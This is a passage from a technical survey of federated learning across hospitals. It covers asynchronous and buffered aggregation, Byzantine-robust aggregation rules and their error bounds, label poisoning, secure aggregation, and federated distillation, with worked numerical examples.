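2. Until the deadline, each client $k$ trains to reduce $F_k(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|w - w^t\|^2$, which is its own error plus a penalty for moving away from $w^t$.
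3. Every client returns its weights, even if it has completed only some of its training steps, and the server averages them.

The penalty, or proximal term, limits how far a fast client moves towards its own best value. Suppose A completes 20 steps before the deadline and B completes 5, with a learning rate of 0.1. The model settles at 3.2 without the penalty ($\lambda = 0$) and at 4.0 with $\lambda = 1$. Both values are much better than 0, but B still has less than its fair influence because its weights have moved less.

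The convergence theorem depends on how much the clients' gradients differ. Let $\beta^2$ be the average of the clients' squared gradients divided by the square of their average gradient, so that $\beta = 1$ if all clients are identical. The theorem can guarantee progress only while $\beta < \sqrt{K}$, where $K$ is the number of clients in a round. This condition is easy to satisfy with hundreds of phones. With only A and B, the condition fails everywhere between 0 and 10, the range that contains every sensible compromise. With twenty hospitals, half like A and half like B, it fails at values within about 1.15 of the best one.

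In simulations on very uneven data, FedProx raised test accuracy by an average of 22 percentage points over FedAvg, which dropped the stragglers. However, Li, Sahu and colleagues reassigned the reduced workloads each round, so the tests did not include a client that was always slow.

### Updating the model as results arrive

Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Asynchronous Federated Optimization*, abolished rounds altogether. Their method, FedAsync, works as follows:

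1. The server sends a client the current weights, labelled with their version number $\tau$.
2. The client trains for several steps, with a penalty like the one in FedProx, and returns its new weights $x_{new}$ and the number $\tau$.
3. The server, which has meanwhile reached version $t$, calculates the staleness $t - \tau$ and sets a mixing weight $\alpha_t = \alpha \cdot s(t-\tau)$.
4. It immediately changes the shared weights to $(1-\alpha_t)\,x_{t-1} + \alpha_t\, x_{new}$.

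The function $s$ reduces the influence of stale updates. One version is $1/\sqrt{1 + \text{staleness}}$, which gives an update with a staleness of 4 about 45% of its normal weight. Another gives full weight up to a staleness of 4 and 9% at 5. In tests on photographs, discounting always worked better than a constant weight. But Xie and colleagues assigned each update's staleness at random, so lateness was unrelated to a client's data.

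FedBuff, by Nguyen, Rabbat and colleagues (2021), in *Federated Learning with Buffered Asynchronous Aggregation*, collects several results before each update:

1. Clients download the latest weights, train at their own pace and send back the change in their weights.
2. The server multiplies each change by $1/\sqrt{1 + \text{staleness}}$ and adds it to a buffer.
3. Once the buffer holds $K$ results (usually ten), the server applies their average and empties the buffer. Clients that are still training carry on from their older version.

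Buffering reduces staleness because the server updates the model less often. A result that would have missed 40 updates under FedAsync misses at most about four with a buffer of ten. The buffer also makes secure aggregation possible, since the server needs only the sum of the results in it. However, the standard masks may not cancel when results in the same buffer started from different model versions. *Secure Aggregation for Buffered Asynchronous Federated Learning* (So and Güler, 2021) presents a protocol that solves this problem, whereas Nguyen and colleagues could rely on a protected area of the server's hardware.

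FedBuff's advantage comes mostly from scale. With 1,000 clients training at once, the best synchronous method needed 1.7 to 3.3 times as many client results as FedBuff to reach the same accuracy. With few clients training at once, the two performed similarly. A federation of five to twenty hospitals is at that lower end, although this comparison doesn't include the hours a synchronous server spends waiting.

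### How much delay slows training

Proofs about delay usually study a simpler method, asynchronous stochastic gradient descent, in which each client returns one gradient and the server applies it on arrival. Older proofs showed that the squared gradient of the error falls to a target $\varepsilon$ after a number of updates of the order of

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\varepsilon^2} + \frac{\tau_{\max}}{\varepsilon}$$

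where $\sigma^2$ is the noise from small batches and $\tau_{\max}$ is the largest staleness of any result. One very late result is enough to ruin this bound. Mishchenko, Bach and colleagues (2022), in *Asynchronous SGD Beats Minibatch SGD Under Arbitrary Delays*, illustrate the problem with one machine that takes a microsecond per gradient and another that takes a second. The slow machine's results have a staleness of a million, yet 99.9999% of all updates have no delay.

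Average staleness is much smaller than maximum staleness. Each time the server applies a result, every other result in progress becomes one update older. With $M$ clients always at work, each update therefore adds $M-1$ to the total staleness, and the average is about $M-1$ however slow the slowest client is. If nine hospitals each return a result every hour and a tenth returns one every week, the slow hospital's results have a staleness of 1,512, but the average is 9.

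*Sharper Convergence Guarantees for Asynchronous SGD for Distributed and Federated Learning* (Koloskova, Stich and Jaggi, 2022) uses this fact to replace $\tau_{\max}$ with $\sqrt{\tau_{\max}\tau_{avg}}$, which is 117 in this federation. If the server also takes smaller steps for unusually stale results, $\tau_{avg}$ alone can replace $\tau_{\max}$. Mishchenko and colleagues independently proved a bound that depends on the number of clients and not on the delays. They compare the real model with an imaginary one that receives each gradient without delay. The two differ only by the gradients still in progress, and there are at most $M-1$ of these, however old they are.

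These bounds apply when all clients draw their data from the same distribution. For clients with different data, the bound of Mishchenko and colleagues has an additional term $\zeta^2$, an upper bound on the squared difference between any client's gradient and the average gradient. More training does not reduce this term. For A and B, $\zeta$ is 5. Even if the unspecified constant in front of the bound is 1, the guarantee allows the model to end up anywhere from 0 to 10, including at either hospital's own best value. If delays are unlimited, some error is unavoidable because the server might receive only one result from the client whose data matter most.

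### The fast hospital and the slow one

If the server applies each result on arrival, A contributes four updates for every one from B. With small steps, the model settles where these balance:

$$4x + (x - 10) = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad x = 2$$

Now let the server discount each result by a factor of 0.9 for every update it has missed. B's results have missed four of A's updates, so they count $0.9^4 = 0.656$. One in four of A's results has missed an update from B and counts 0.9, and the other three count fully. The balance becomes

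$$3.9x + 0.656(x-10) = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad x \approx 1.44$$

The discount therefore moves the model further away from the fair value of 5. Stronger discounts do more harm:

| What the server does | Model settles near | Error at A | Error at B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits for both | 5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Updates on arrival | 2 | 2.0 | 32.0 |
| Discounts by 0.9 per missed update | 1.4 | 1.0 | 36.6 |
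| Discounts by $1/\sqrt{1 + \text{staleness}}$ | 1.1 | 0.6 | 39.8 |
| Discards results that missed more than three updates | 0 | 0 | 50.0 |

A buffer does not correct this. If it holds five results, B's staleness falls to at most one, but A still supplies four of every five results. Koloskova and colleagues warn that step sizes adapted to delay favour fast clients and lead to "the wrong objective" when clients' data differ. They also note that FedBuff's proof assumes each arriving result is equally likely to come from any client, which a server cannot arrange.

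With larger steps, an old gradient may push the model past its target, and discounting it with a lower weight keeps training stable. *Mitigating Participation Imbalance Bias in Asynchronous Federated Learning* (Chang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) separates the error in each update into batch noise, bias from unequal contributions, and delay. A discount reduces the error from delay but adds to the bias if the same hospital is always late.

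### Corrections and their costs

The server could count each of B's results four times, much as it would for a hospital that is often absent. This restores the value of 5 but gives more weight to the stalest results, so the steps have to be smaller.

Koloskova and colleagues instead have the server choose the next client at random, whether or not that client has finished its previous task. Each hospital then receives the same number of tasks on average, and training provably converges to the right target. However, tasks pile up at slow clients. B would have to supply half of all results, so the server would receive at most one result every two hours on average, no faster than if it waited for both hospitals in every round.

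ACE, the method of Chang and colleagues, works like MIFA but without rounds. The server updates the model with the average of all stored gradients each time a new one arrives. A and B always have equal weight, so the model settles at 5. The error bound no longer contains $\zeta$. The main drawback is more communication, because the theorem covers only one gradient step per message, whereas a FedAvg client can take hundreds per message.

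ACE also needs every client to stay active and every delay to stay below a maximum. A variant called ACED ignores entries older than a chosen number of updates, so hospitals that have left stop affecting the model. But a limit of three updates would exclude B permanently and return the model to 0. In a simulation with 100 clients, limits between 10 and 50 worked well.

Maranjyan and Richtárik (2025), in *Ringleader ASGD*, control delay without discarding anything. They name hospitals with different patient populations as a case in which it is unrealistic to assume similar data. Their method alternates between two phases:

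1. The server collects gradients until it has at least one from every client. Fast clients keep computing at the same weights, and the server averages each client's gradients into one entry.
2. The server makes exactly one update per client, each time using the average of all entries, and sends the new weights to the client whose result has just arrived. It saves any extra gradients for the next collection phase.

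A can supply several gradients while B computes one. The extra gradients make A's entry more precise but give it no extra influence. With $n$ clients, no gradient is more than $2n-2$ updates old, which is 8 for five hospitals and 38 for twenty. The two phases together take at most twice as long as the slowest client needs for one gradient, or eight hours for A and B.

The proof also shows how little speed there is to gain. If $h_{\max}$ is the slowest client's time per gradient and $h_{avg}$ the average time, the total training time is proportional to

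$$h_{\max} + h_{avg}\,\frac{\sigma^2}{n\varepsilon}$$

A server that waits for one gradient from everyone has $h_{\max}$ in both terms. Compared with that server, the second term for A and B falls from 4 hours to 2.5 hours per unit of noise, while the first stays at 4 hours. According to Maranjyan and Richtárik, Tyurin and Richtárik (2024) proved that no method of this kind can do better, up to a constant factor, when data differ arbitrarily. They also gave a synchronous method, Malenia SGD, that reaches the same limit. A hospital federation can therefore get most of the theoretical benefit by waiting for everyone and letting the fast hospitals process more batches in the meantime. If the batches are large enough for noise to be low, waiting for one gradient from each hospital is about as fast.

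### Which assumptions hospitals can meet

The server can check whether results meet a limit on delay because it knows which model version it sent to each hospital. It can enforce the limit by discarding late results, but this excludes slow hospitals. Pausing updates until those results arrive keeps every hospital in, and the only drawback is slower training. Without such a pause, in a federation of twenty hospitals where the slowest takes ten times as long as the others, its results would be about 190 updates out of date.

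A limit on the differences between clients is much harder to establish because it has to hold for every setting of the weights. The hospitals could compare gradients at the models they reach during training, unless secure aggregation hides them, but they could not check every other model. Even two hospitals with simple error functions can break the assumption. If B's error were $(x-10)^2$, twice as steep as before, the difference between its gradient and A's would grow without limit as $x$ moved away from the values that matter. Where a limit exists, the bound may still leave an error as large as that limit.

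Recent proofs often still assume bounded staleness and bounded differences. *FedRAW* (2026), which addresses slow clients with rare diagnoses or other rare labels, makes both assumptions and also requires stable participation rates. *On the Push-Based Asynchronous Federated Learning* (2026) makes both assumptions too. *FedSteer* (2026) corrects stored gradients for their age, but its bound leaves an error that does not vanish, and it requires clients to take part independently of one another. *Unbounded Gradients in Federated Learning with Buffered Asynchronous Aggregation* (Toghani and Uribe, 2022) removes a different assumption, a limit on gradient size, from the analysis of FedBuff. Xiang and colleagues, however, prove that FedSWE converges with no leftover error and without limits on staleness or gradients, though they still need each hospital's average chance of taking part to stay above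 a minimum.

Delays can also depend on the data within one hospital. The delay-adaptive steps of Mishchenko and colleagues require the delay to be independent of the examples in a batch. Delays caused by a slow network connection meet this requirement, but a batch of unusually large scans takes longer to process, and those scans may come from unusual patients.

No federation can verify in advance that every hospital will eventually return. With five to twenty hospitals, each can at least sign an agreement to return, and staff can call when a result is overdue. Neither is possible with a million phones. If a hospital leaves anyway, Ringleader ASGD waits indefinitely in its collection phase, which at least alerts the engineers. ACE keeps using the hospital's last gradient and produces updates that look normal.

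## Proofs about faulty updates

Unlike an absent or late hospital, a faulty one sends incorrect results. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) points out that a single incorrect result can skew an average by any amount. Suppose five hospitals with equal amounts of data each send a gradient for the same weight. Four send 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0, and the fifth sends 50 because of a scaling bug. The correct value is about 1, but the mean is 10.8, while the median is 1.0.

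### Four robust rules

The server combines updates with a robust rule instead of averaging them. In the definitions below, $n$ is the number of clients and $f$ is the number of faulty clients the server is set up to tolerate.

- Coordinate-wise median: for each weight separately, the server takes the median of the clients' values.
- Trimmed mean: for each weight separately, the server removes the $f$ largest and $f$ smallest values and averages the rest.
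- Geometric median: the server finds the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates, treating each update as a single point in a space with one dimension per weight.
- Krum: the server gives each update a score, which is the sum of its squared distances to the $n-f-2$ updates nearest to it. It then adopts the one update with the lowest score.

With $f = 1$, Krum compares each of the five updates with its two nearest neighbours. Each update of 1.0 scores 0.01, the updates of 0.9 and 1.1 each score 0.02, and the update of 50 scores about 4,792.

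| Rule | Result for the five updates | Faulty clients tolerated | Fewest hospitals for one fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10.8 | none | none |
| Coordinate-wise median | 1.0 | fewer than half | 3 |
| Trimmed mean | 1.03 | fewer than half | 3 |
| Geometric median | 1.0 | fewer than half | 3 |
| Krum | 1.0 | at most $(n-3)/2$ | 5 |

These limits hold even if different clients are faulty in different rounds. *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Chen, Su and Xu, 2017) includes this case in its proof. Small federations have fewer options than the table suggests. Malkani notes that with four hospitals, Krum cannot be used and the trimmed mean becomes the median, since only the two middle values remain.

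### How close a robust rule must come

*Fixing by Mixing* gives a definition that covers all four rules. A rule $F$ is $(f, \kappa)$-robust if, for any updates $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and any group $S$ of $n-f$ of them,

$$\|F(x_1,\dots,x_n)-\bar{x}_S\|^2 \;\le\; \kappa\cdot\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\|x_i-\bar{x}_S\|^2$$

where $\bar{x}_S$ is the group's average. The right-hand side is $\kappa$ times the group's variance. The condition has to hold for every possible group because the server does not know which clients are honest. In the example, the four honest updates have an average of 1.0 and a variance of 0.005, so a rule with $\kappa = 1$ can be off by at most 0.07, whatever the fifth hospital sends.

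No rule can have a $\kappa$ below $r = f/(n-2f)$. The values below leave out constant factors:

| Rule | $\kappa$ | One fault in 5 | One fault in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | $r(1+r)$ | 0.44 | 0.06 |
| Krum | $1+r$ | 1.33 | 1.06 |
| Either median | $(1+r)^2$ | 1.78 | 1.11 |
| Lowest possible | $r$ | 0.33 | 0.06 |

A larger federation makes the trimmed mean much more accurate but hardly helps Krum or the medians. *Fixing by Mixing* corrects this by adding a step called nearest-neighbour mixing. Before applying the rule, the server replaces each update with the average of the $n-f$ updates nearest to it, including itself. This brings $\kappa$ down to the order of $f/n$ for all four rules.

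The server has to choose $f$ in advance. If it prepares for one fault and two of the five hospitals send 50, the trimmed mean removes only one of the 50s and returns about 17. Preparing for too many faults is safer, since *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) proves that a rule keeps its $\kappa$ when fewer clients are faulty than it was set for. But that $\kappa$ may be high. For a trimmed mean with ten hospitals, it is about 0.14 when the rule is set for one fault and 1.31 when set for three.

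For training as a whole, *Fixing by Mixing* proves that gradient descent with such a rule reaches, after $T$ steps, a model $\hat\theta$ with

$$\|\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{H}}(\hat\theta)\|^2 \;\le\; 4\kappa G^2 + \frac{4L\Delta_0}{T}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{H}}$ is the honest clients' average error, and $\Delta_0$ is the gap between its starting value and its lowest possible value. $G^2$ is an upper bound on the average squared difference between an honest client's gradient and the honest average. The second term shrinks as training goes on, but the first does not.

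### An error that training cannot remove

A better proof could not remove the first term. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, prove that every algorithm has a worst case in which the squared gradient stays at least on the order of $\delta\zeta^2$, however long it trains. Here $\delta$ is the share of faulty clients, and $\zeta^2$ bounds the differences between honest ones, as $G^2$ does above. This limit arises for the same reason as in the earlier example of three hospitals reporting 0, 0 and 4.

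Extending that example to ten hospitals shows how the error grows with the number of faulty ones. Suppose exactly $f$ hospitals are faulty, $f$ report that the best value for a weight is 10, and the others report 0. If the hospitals reporting 10 are faulty, the right answer is 0. If the faulty ones are among those reporting 0, the right answer is the average of the values from the remaining hospitals, $10f/(10-f)$. The server's safest choice is halfway between these two answers.

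| Faulty hospitals | Possible right answers | Unavoidable error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 0 or 1.11 | 0.56 |
| 2 of 10 | 0 or 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 3 of 10 | 0 or 4.29 | 2.14 |
| 4 of 10 | 0 or 6.67 | 3.33 |

*Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) uses a similar construction, in which two training problems have different best models but a robust rule returns the same result for both.

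The tightest result so far comes from Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*. They let the differences between honest clients grow with the overall gradient, up to $G^2 + B^2\|\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{H}}\|^2$. This weaker assumption fits hospitals A and B even when B's error is $(x-10)^2$, the case that no fixed limit could cover. With $B^2 = 1/3$, a $G^2$ of 67 is enough. Ruan and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds that both have the order

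$$\frac{\kappa G^2}{1-\kappa B^2}$$

For one fault in five hospitals, the lowest possible $\kappa$ is 1/3. The error floor at $B^2 = 1.5$ is then twice the floor at $B^2 = 0$, and it grows without limit as $B^2$ approaches 3. The lower bound uses a rule that Ruan and colleagues constructed to be as bad as its $\kappa$ allows, so a rule such as the trimmed mean may do better. They also cite an earlier bound by Allouah and colleagues that applies to any deterministic algorithm and becomes infinite when the faulty share reaches $1/(2+B^2)$. At $B^2 = 2$ that share is a quarter, so a federation of four hospitals has no guarantee against a single fault.

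Small batches add another error term, $\kappa\sigma^2/(1-\kappa B^2)$, where $\sigma^2$ is the batch noise. Ruan and colleagues prove that this term fades during training if each client sends momentum, a running average of its recent gradients. Momentum does not reduce the error caused by differences between hospitals.

The floor disappears if a single model is the best one for every honest hospital, because $G$ is then zero. Karimireddy and colleagues consider this realistic for neural networks with enough weights to fit all the training data. Their theorem also requires $B^2 < 1/(60c\delta)$, where $c$ depends on the rule. With one faulty hospital in five and $c = 1$, $B^2$ must be below 0.083. If two hospitals give different diagnoses to identical-looking lesions, no model can fit both, so the assumption of a shared best model fails. Even where it holds, a perfect fit to the training images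 does not guarantee good results on new patients.

### When the unusual hospital is right

Now suppose the fifth hospital has no bug but treats unusual patients, so its correct gradient is 3.0. The mean of the five updates is 1.4, but all four robust rules return the same results as when it sent 50, and would do so if it sent 30 or 300. Nearest-neighbour mixing does not help either, because it turns the five updates into four values of 1.0 and one of 1.525, and their median is still 1.0.

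This bias comes with protection against faulty updates. According to Ruan and colleagues, Yang and colleagues (2025) proved that even when every client is honest, the worst-case squared error of a robust rule is at least $f/(n-f)$ times the variance of the updates. For a rule that tolerates one fault in five, this bound is a quarter of the variance. In the example, the median's squared error is 0.16 and the variance is 0.644, a ratio of almost exactly a quarter.

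Taking the median of each weight separately can prevent a model from learning to recognise rare diseases. Suppose three hospitals each treat a different rare disease, and each sends an update of 1 for the weight that helps to recognise its own disease and 0 for the other two weights. The median for every weight is 0, so the model learns none of the three diseases. The mean and the geometric median are both 1/3 for every weight.

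Karimireddy and colleagues demonstrated the effect with 20 honest clients and handwritten digits, some much more common than others. Averaging classified 98.8% of test images correctly, Krum 89.9%, the geometric median 82.6% and the coordinate-wise median 80.4%. The robust rules had learned only the two or three most common digits. Averaging random pairs of updates before applying each rule, a step called bucketing, raised their accuracy to between 93.3% and 97.3%. Small federations can do little bucketing because the server needs more than $2f$ buckets. According to Malkani, bucketing is impossible with four hospitals and leaves only three buckets with six.

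In real hospital data, large sites can be outliers too. In the skin-lesion dataset, Malkani found that the largest centre sent some of the most distant updates, and the unweighted geometric median reduced its influence to 43% of an equal share. Accuracy at the smallest centre rose from 76.6% to 91.3%, but accuracy averaged over all diagnoses fell from 49.6% to 44.2%.

Weighting hospitals by how much data they have creates a different problem. The largest skin-lesion centre has more than half of the training images, so a weighted median always equals that centre's update. Accuracy at the second-largest centre fell from 74.3% with weighted averaging to 43.1% with the weighted median, and the five smaller centres gained almost nothing from taking part. When the largest centre was faulty, the model did little better than guessing. Malkani tested only linear models, but this failure follows from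 how a weighted median is calculated and would affect any model.

Even a rule that works cannot replace the good data lost when a hospital is faulty. When the largest skin-lesion centre was faulty, the unweighted medians, trimmed mean and centred clipping (described next) lost 7.5 to 10.4 percentage points because the centre's good data were missing, and only another 2.3 to 3.8 points because of its bad updates.

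Centred clipping is a compromise between keeping and discarding outliers. If an update is further than a radius $\tau$ from a reference point, such as the previous round's result, the server moves it to that distance before averaging. With a reference of 1.0 and a radius of 0.5, both the faulty 50 and the legitimate 3.0 become 1.5, and the average is 1.1. The unusual hospital keeps some influence, and the faulty one is limited to the same amount. In Malkani's tests without faults, unweighted clipping was never more than 0.2 points worse than unweighted averaging. However, the proof that Karimireddy and colleagues cite for clipping allows at most 10% of clients to be faulty, so it does not cover even one fault in a federation of fewer than ten hospitals. The right radius also depends on how much honest hospitals' updates differ, which the server does not know.

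Filters that reject large updates can also harm the patients the model serves worst. *FUSE* (2026) tested these filters in a form of training that gives extra weight to clients with high errors. One rejected 22.2% to 35.7% of the honest updates with the highest errors, and up to 91.7% under one attack. It caught 61.1% to 68.6% of the faulty updates. The paper's own filter rejected at most 9.7% of those honest updates and caught at least 85.7% of the faulty ones.

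The risk for a minority population therefore depends on where its members receive care. If most of them attend one hospital, a robust rule may remove that hospital's influence. If they are spread thinly over all hospitals, no hospital's update stands out because of them, but they are still a small part of every average. In either case, average accuracy can hide the harm, especially if nobody checks the results by subgroup, as *Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) warns.

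*FedPCA* (2025) tries to distinguish clients with mislabelled data from those with rare data. Each client reports its error and a score for how dispersed its data are. Clients with high errors and low dispersion probably have rare data, while errors that are unexpectedly high for a client's dispersion suggest wrong labels. The method assumes that clients report honestly, which is reasonable for accidental labelling errors but not for Byzantine clients.

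### Whether noisy data need worst-case defences

A hospital with wrong diagnoses in its records still runs the training program correctly, so unlike the Byzantine clients in the proofs, it cannot choose its update to do the most damage.

Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, argue that worst-case defences are nevertheless appropriate. They prove that if $f$ of $n$ clients train correctly on arbitrarily corrupted data, no algorithm of the usual kind can guarantee an error below the order of $\frac{f}{n}\cdot\frac{\zeta^2}{\mu}$. The trimmed mean with momentum reaches the same order even against Byzantine clients, so defending against the worst case does not worsen the order of the guaranteed error.

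Farhadkhani and colleagues also consider errors scattered across all hospitals. If $b$ of every client's $m$ examples are corrupt, the unavoidable error is of the order of $\frac{b}{m}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{\mu}$, where $\sigma^2$ measures how much gradients vary between examples at the same hospital. Suppose ten hospitals have 1,000 scans each, and 1,000 of the 10,000 scans are corrupt. The error is of the order of $0.1\,\zeta^2/\mu$ if all the corrupt scans are at one hospital, and $0.1\,\sigma^2/\mu$ if each hospital has 100 of them. Concentrated errors therefore do more harm when hospitals differ greatly.

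*Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) reaches a different conclusion for wrong labels alone. In a simple classifier, the gradient from one image is its pixel values multiplied by (predicted probability − label). If the model gives a 0.7 probability of melanoma, the multiplier is −0.3 when the label is melanoma and 0.7 when it is wrongly benign. The multiplier always lies between −1 and 1, which limits how far a wrong label can shift the gradient, whereas the scaling bug that produced 50 has no such limit.

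Let $\delta$ be the share of clients that are faulty, $\xi$ the largest distance between an honest client's gradient and the honest average, and $A$ the largest distance between a mislabelled client's gradient and that same average. Peng and colleagues prove that the error left after training is of the order of $\delta^2A^2$ for plain averaging and $\rho^2\xi^2$ for a robust rule, with the same constants. Here $\rho$ measures the rule's accuracy, much as $\kappa$ does, and is at least $\delta/(1-2\delta)$ when $\delta$ is below one third. If one hospital in five has mislabelled data, $\delta$ is 0.2 and $\rho$ is at least 0.33, so averaging has the smaller error bound whenever $A$ is less than about 1.67 times $\xi$.

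For example, suppose four honest hospitals send 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 3.0, which average 1.5. A fifth has so many wrong labels that its gradients cancel out, and it sends 0. The mean of all five is 1.2, which is 0.3 below the honest average, while the median is 1.0, which is 0.5 below it. If the fifth had sent −50, the mean would have been −8.8.

The advantage of averaging depends on large differences between honest clients. Peng and colleagues trained digit and photograph classifiers with ten clients, one of which had wrong labels. When each client had examples of only one class, averaging was the most accurate method. When the examples were divided at random, averaging was clearly the worst in the simplest model. Most hospitals see several diagnoses and lie somewhere between these extremes. The server cannot calculate $A$ and $\xi$ to find out where they lie, because it does not know which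 hospital has wrong labels.

The two papers do not contradict each other because, as Peng and colleagues point out, Farhadkhani and colleagues allow corrupt data to disturb the gradient without limit. *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2026) makes the case for averaging in networks without a central server. The theorem about wrong labels does not cover image noise, but a similar argument may apply to simple classifiers, since the pixels of a blurred or inverted scan still lie within a fixed range.

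These results concern errors on the training data. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2025) studies the gap between those errors and errors on new data. It measures how much a model can change when one honest training example changes, since a model that depends heavily on single examples may perform worse on new ones. Corrupt data add on the order of $f/(n-f)$ to this sensitivity, while Byzantine clients can add at least $\sqrt{f/(n-2f)}$ when they make up a third or more of the federation. With four faulty hospitals out of ten ($f=4$, $n=10$), these expressions are 0.67 and 1.41. The paper has no strong lower bound for Byzantine clients when only one hospital in ten is faulty, so the theory does not show whether the difference matters in a typical hospital federation.

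### Filtering under secure aggregation

Robust rules need individual updates, but secure aggregation lets the server see only their sum. In the opening example, the sum is 54. Five hospitals that each sent 10.8 would produce the same sum, but the median would be 10.8 instead of 1.0, so the server cannot distinguish the two cases from the sum alone. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues classify defences against faulty clients and protections for privacy separately, but here the privacy protection interferes with the defence.

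One way to combine secure aggregation with a robust rule is to run secure aggregation within small groups and apply the robust rule to the group averages, as in bucketing. With six hospitals in three pairs, a single fault affects only one pair, so the median of the three averages stays within the range of the honest pairs' averages. This weakens privacy because each hospital's update is hidden among two instead of six. If one hospital in a pair reveals its update, the server can subtract it from the sum to recover the other's.

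Alternatively, each hospital can attach a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that its hidden update lies within an agreed distance of a public reference point. The server rejects any update without a valid proof and adds up the rest. With five hospitals and a distance of 0.5, a faulty one can shift the average by at most 0.2 per round. This limits the damage in each round but does not identify the faulty hospital, which could shift the average in the same direction every time. The hospital with the legitimate gradient of 3.0 would have to shorten its update to pass.

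In secure multiparty computation, several computers jointly calculate the median or another robust rule on encrypted or divided inputs and reveal only the result. If the cryptography holds, the result has the same $\kappa$, error floor and bias against unusual hospitals as the ordinary rule. The calculation is much slower than a sum because the computers have to compare hidden numbers for every model weight.

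For accidental faults, a simpler check may catch the worst cases: each hospital's software can check the size of its update before masking it. This would stop the scaling bug unless the check is broken. An update computed from wrongly labeled data would usually pass, because its size is normal.

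## Sharing predictions instead of model weights

In federated distillation, hospitals send predicted probabilities instead of model weights, which limits the harm that a faulty hospital can do even if the server uses plain averaging. A probability always lies between 0 and 1, whereas a scaling bug can turn a weight of 0.20 into 20, and the server has no general rule for which weights are too large. Researchers developed the method mainly because it needs less communication and lets hospitals use different kinds of models.

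### One round of distillation

Engineers first used distillation to compress models, by training a small "student" network to reproduce the outputs of a large "teacher". In a federation, the hospitals' models are the teachers and the server's model is the student. In the version that Roux and colleagues study, a round has four steps:

1. The server sends its current model to the hospitals, and each hospital trains a copy on its own patients.
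2. Each hospital runs its trained model on every image in the proxy dataset and sends the server the predicted probabilities.
3. The server averages the hospitals' probabilities for each image.
4. The server trains its own model to reproduce these averages.

Some versions send no weights in either direction. In *Communication-Efficient Federated Distillation* (2020) and *Who to Trust?* (2025), the server returns the averaged predictions, and each hospital trains its own model on them. Hospitals can then use different network designs. A hospital that sorts 10,000 proxy images into four diagnoses sends 40,000 numbers, however large its model is.

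The hospitals usually soften their predictions first. A network computes a raw score $z_c$, called a logit, for each diagnosis $c$, and converts the scores into probabilities with

$$p_c = \frac{\exp(z_c/\tau)}{\sum_{j}\exp(z_j/\tau)}$$

where $\tau$ is the temperature. Scores of 4, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02 at $\tau = 1$, and 0.74, 0.16 and 0.10 at $\tau = 2$. The softer version gives the student more information about which other diagnoses the teacher considers plausible.

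For each proxy image $x$, the server computes the average $\bar p(x) = \sum_k w_k\, p_k(x)$, where $p_k$ is hospital $k$'s prediction. The hospital weights $w_k$ add up to 1 and may be equal or proportional to the amount of data. Freire, Andrade and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Knowledge Distillation in Federated Learning*, give the usual training loss for the server's model, whose predictions are $p_S$:

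$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(y,\, p_S(x)\big) + \lambda\tau^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\bar p(x)\,\|\,p_S^{(\tau)}(x)\big)$$

The first term, the cross-entropy, is large when the server's model gives the correct diagnosis $y$ a low probability. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's softened predictions are from the hospitals' average, and is zero when they match. The factor $\tau^2$ compensates for the smaller gradients that softening produces, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. If the proxy images have no labels, $\lambda$ is 1 and the server learns only from the hospitals' predictions.

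### Finding a proxy dataset

The proxy images must resemble the hospitals' own images, and every hospital must be allowed to see them. Freire and colleagues reviewed 51 studies of federated distillation published between 2020 and 2025. Only ten used an existing public dataset, while 39 used artificial images or a mix of real and artificial ones. The reviewers cite the diagnosis of rare diseases as a task with no suitable public data.

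A poorly chosen proxy dataset can make the method inaccurate even if every client works correctly. In one test on photographs in 100 categories, Roux and colleagues tried two other photograph collections as the proxy dataset, and neither gave good accuracy. They then used the clients' own training images, which they acknowledge is unrealistic.

The proxy dataset also limits what the server can learn from each hospital. Suppose one hospital has an old scanner that produces dark images, and all the proxy images are bright. The hospital's model may be excellent at reading dark scans, but the server never receives its predictions for any, so the server's own model cannot learn to read them.

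On the other hand, some faults are easier to detect from predictions than from weights. If a hospital's export script inverts every scan, its model will probably do badly on proxy images that aren't inverted. The server can detect this if it knows the correct diagnosis for some of those images. But the hospital with the old scanner may fail the same check, even though its model works well on its own patients.

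### Methods that also share weights

Some methods combine distillation with weight sharing, which removes the limit on the harm a faulty client can do. In FedDF, which Lin and colleagues proposed in 2020, the clients send their weights to the server. The server averages the weights, runs each client's model on unlabelled images that the server holds, and trains the averaged model to match the clients' combined outputs. A client with faulty weights therefore corrupts both the averaged model and the outputs it is trained to match.

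Sturluson, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2021) point out in *FedRAD* that FedDF has another weakness, because it averages the raw scores before converting them to probabilities. Suppose nine hospitals each give scores of 2 for cancer and 0 for no cancer, which is a cancer probability of 0.88. A tenth gives 0 for cancer and 100 for no cancer. The average scores are then 1.8 and 10, so the probability of cancer falls to 0.0003. Converting each hospital's scores first and then averaging would have given 0.79. This matters for much of the field because 27 of the 51 studies reviewed by Freire and colleagues exchange raw scores.

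FedRAD, by Sturluson and colleagues, takes the median of the raw scores instead of the mean. It also counts how often each client supplies the median, and gives clients with low counts less weight when it averages the models. In tests on handwritten digits, ten clients added strong random noise to their model weights. The table shows the percentage of test images that each method misclassified.

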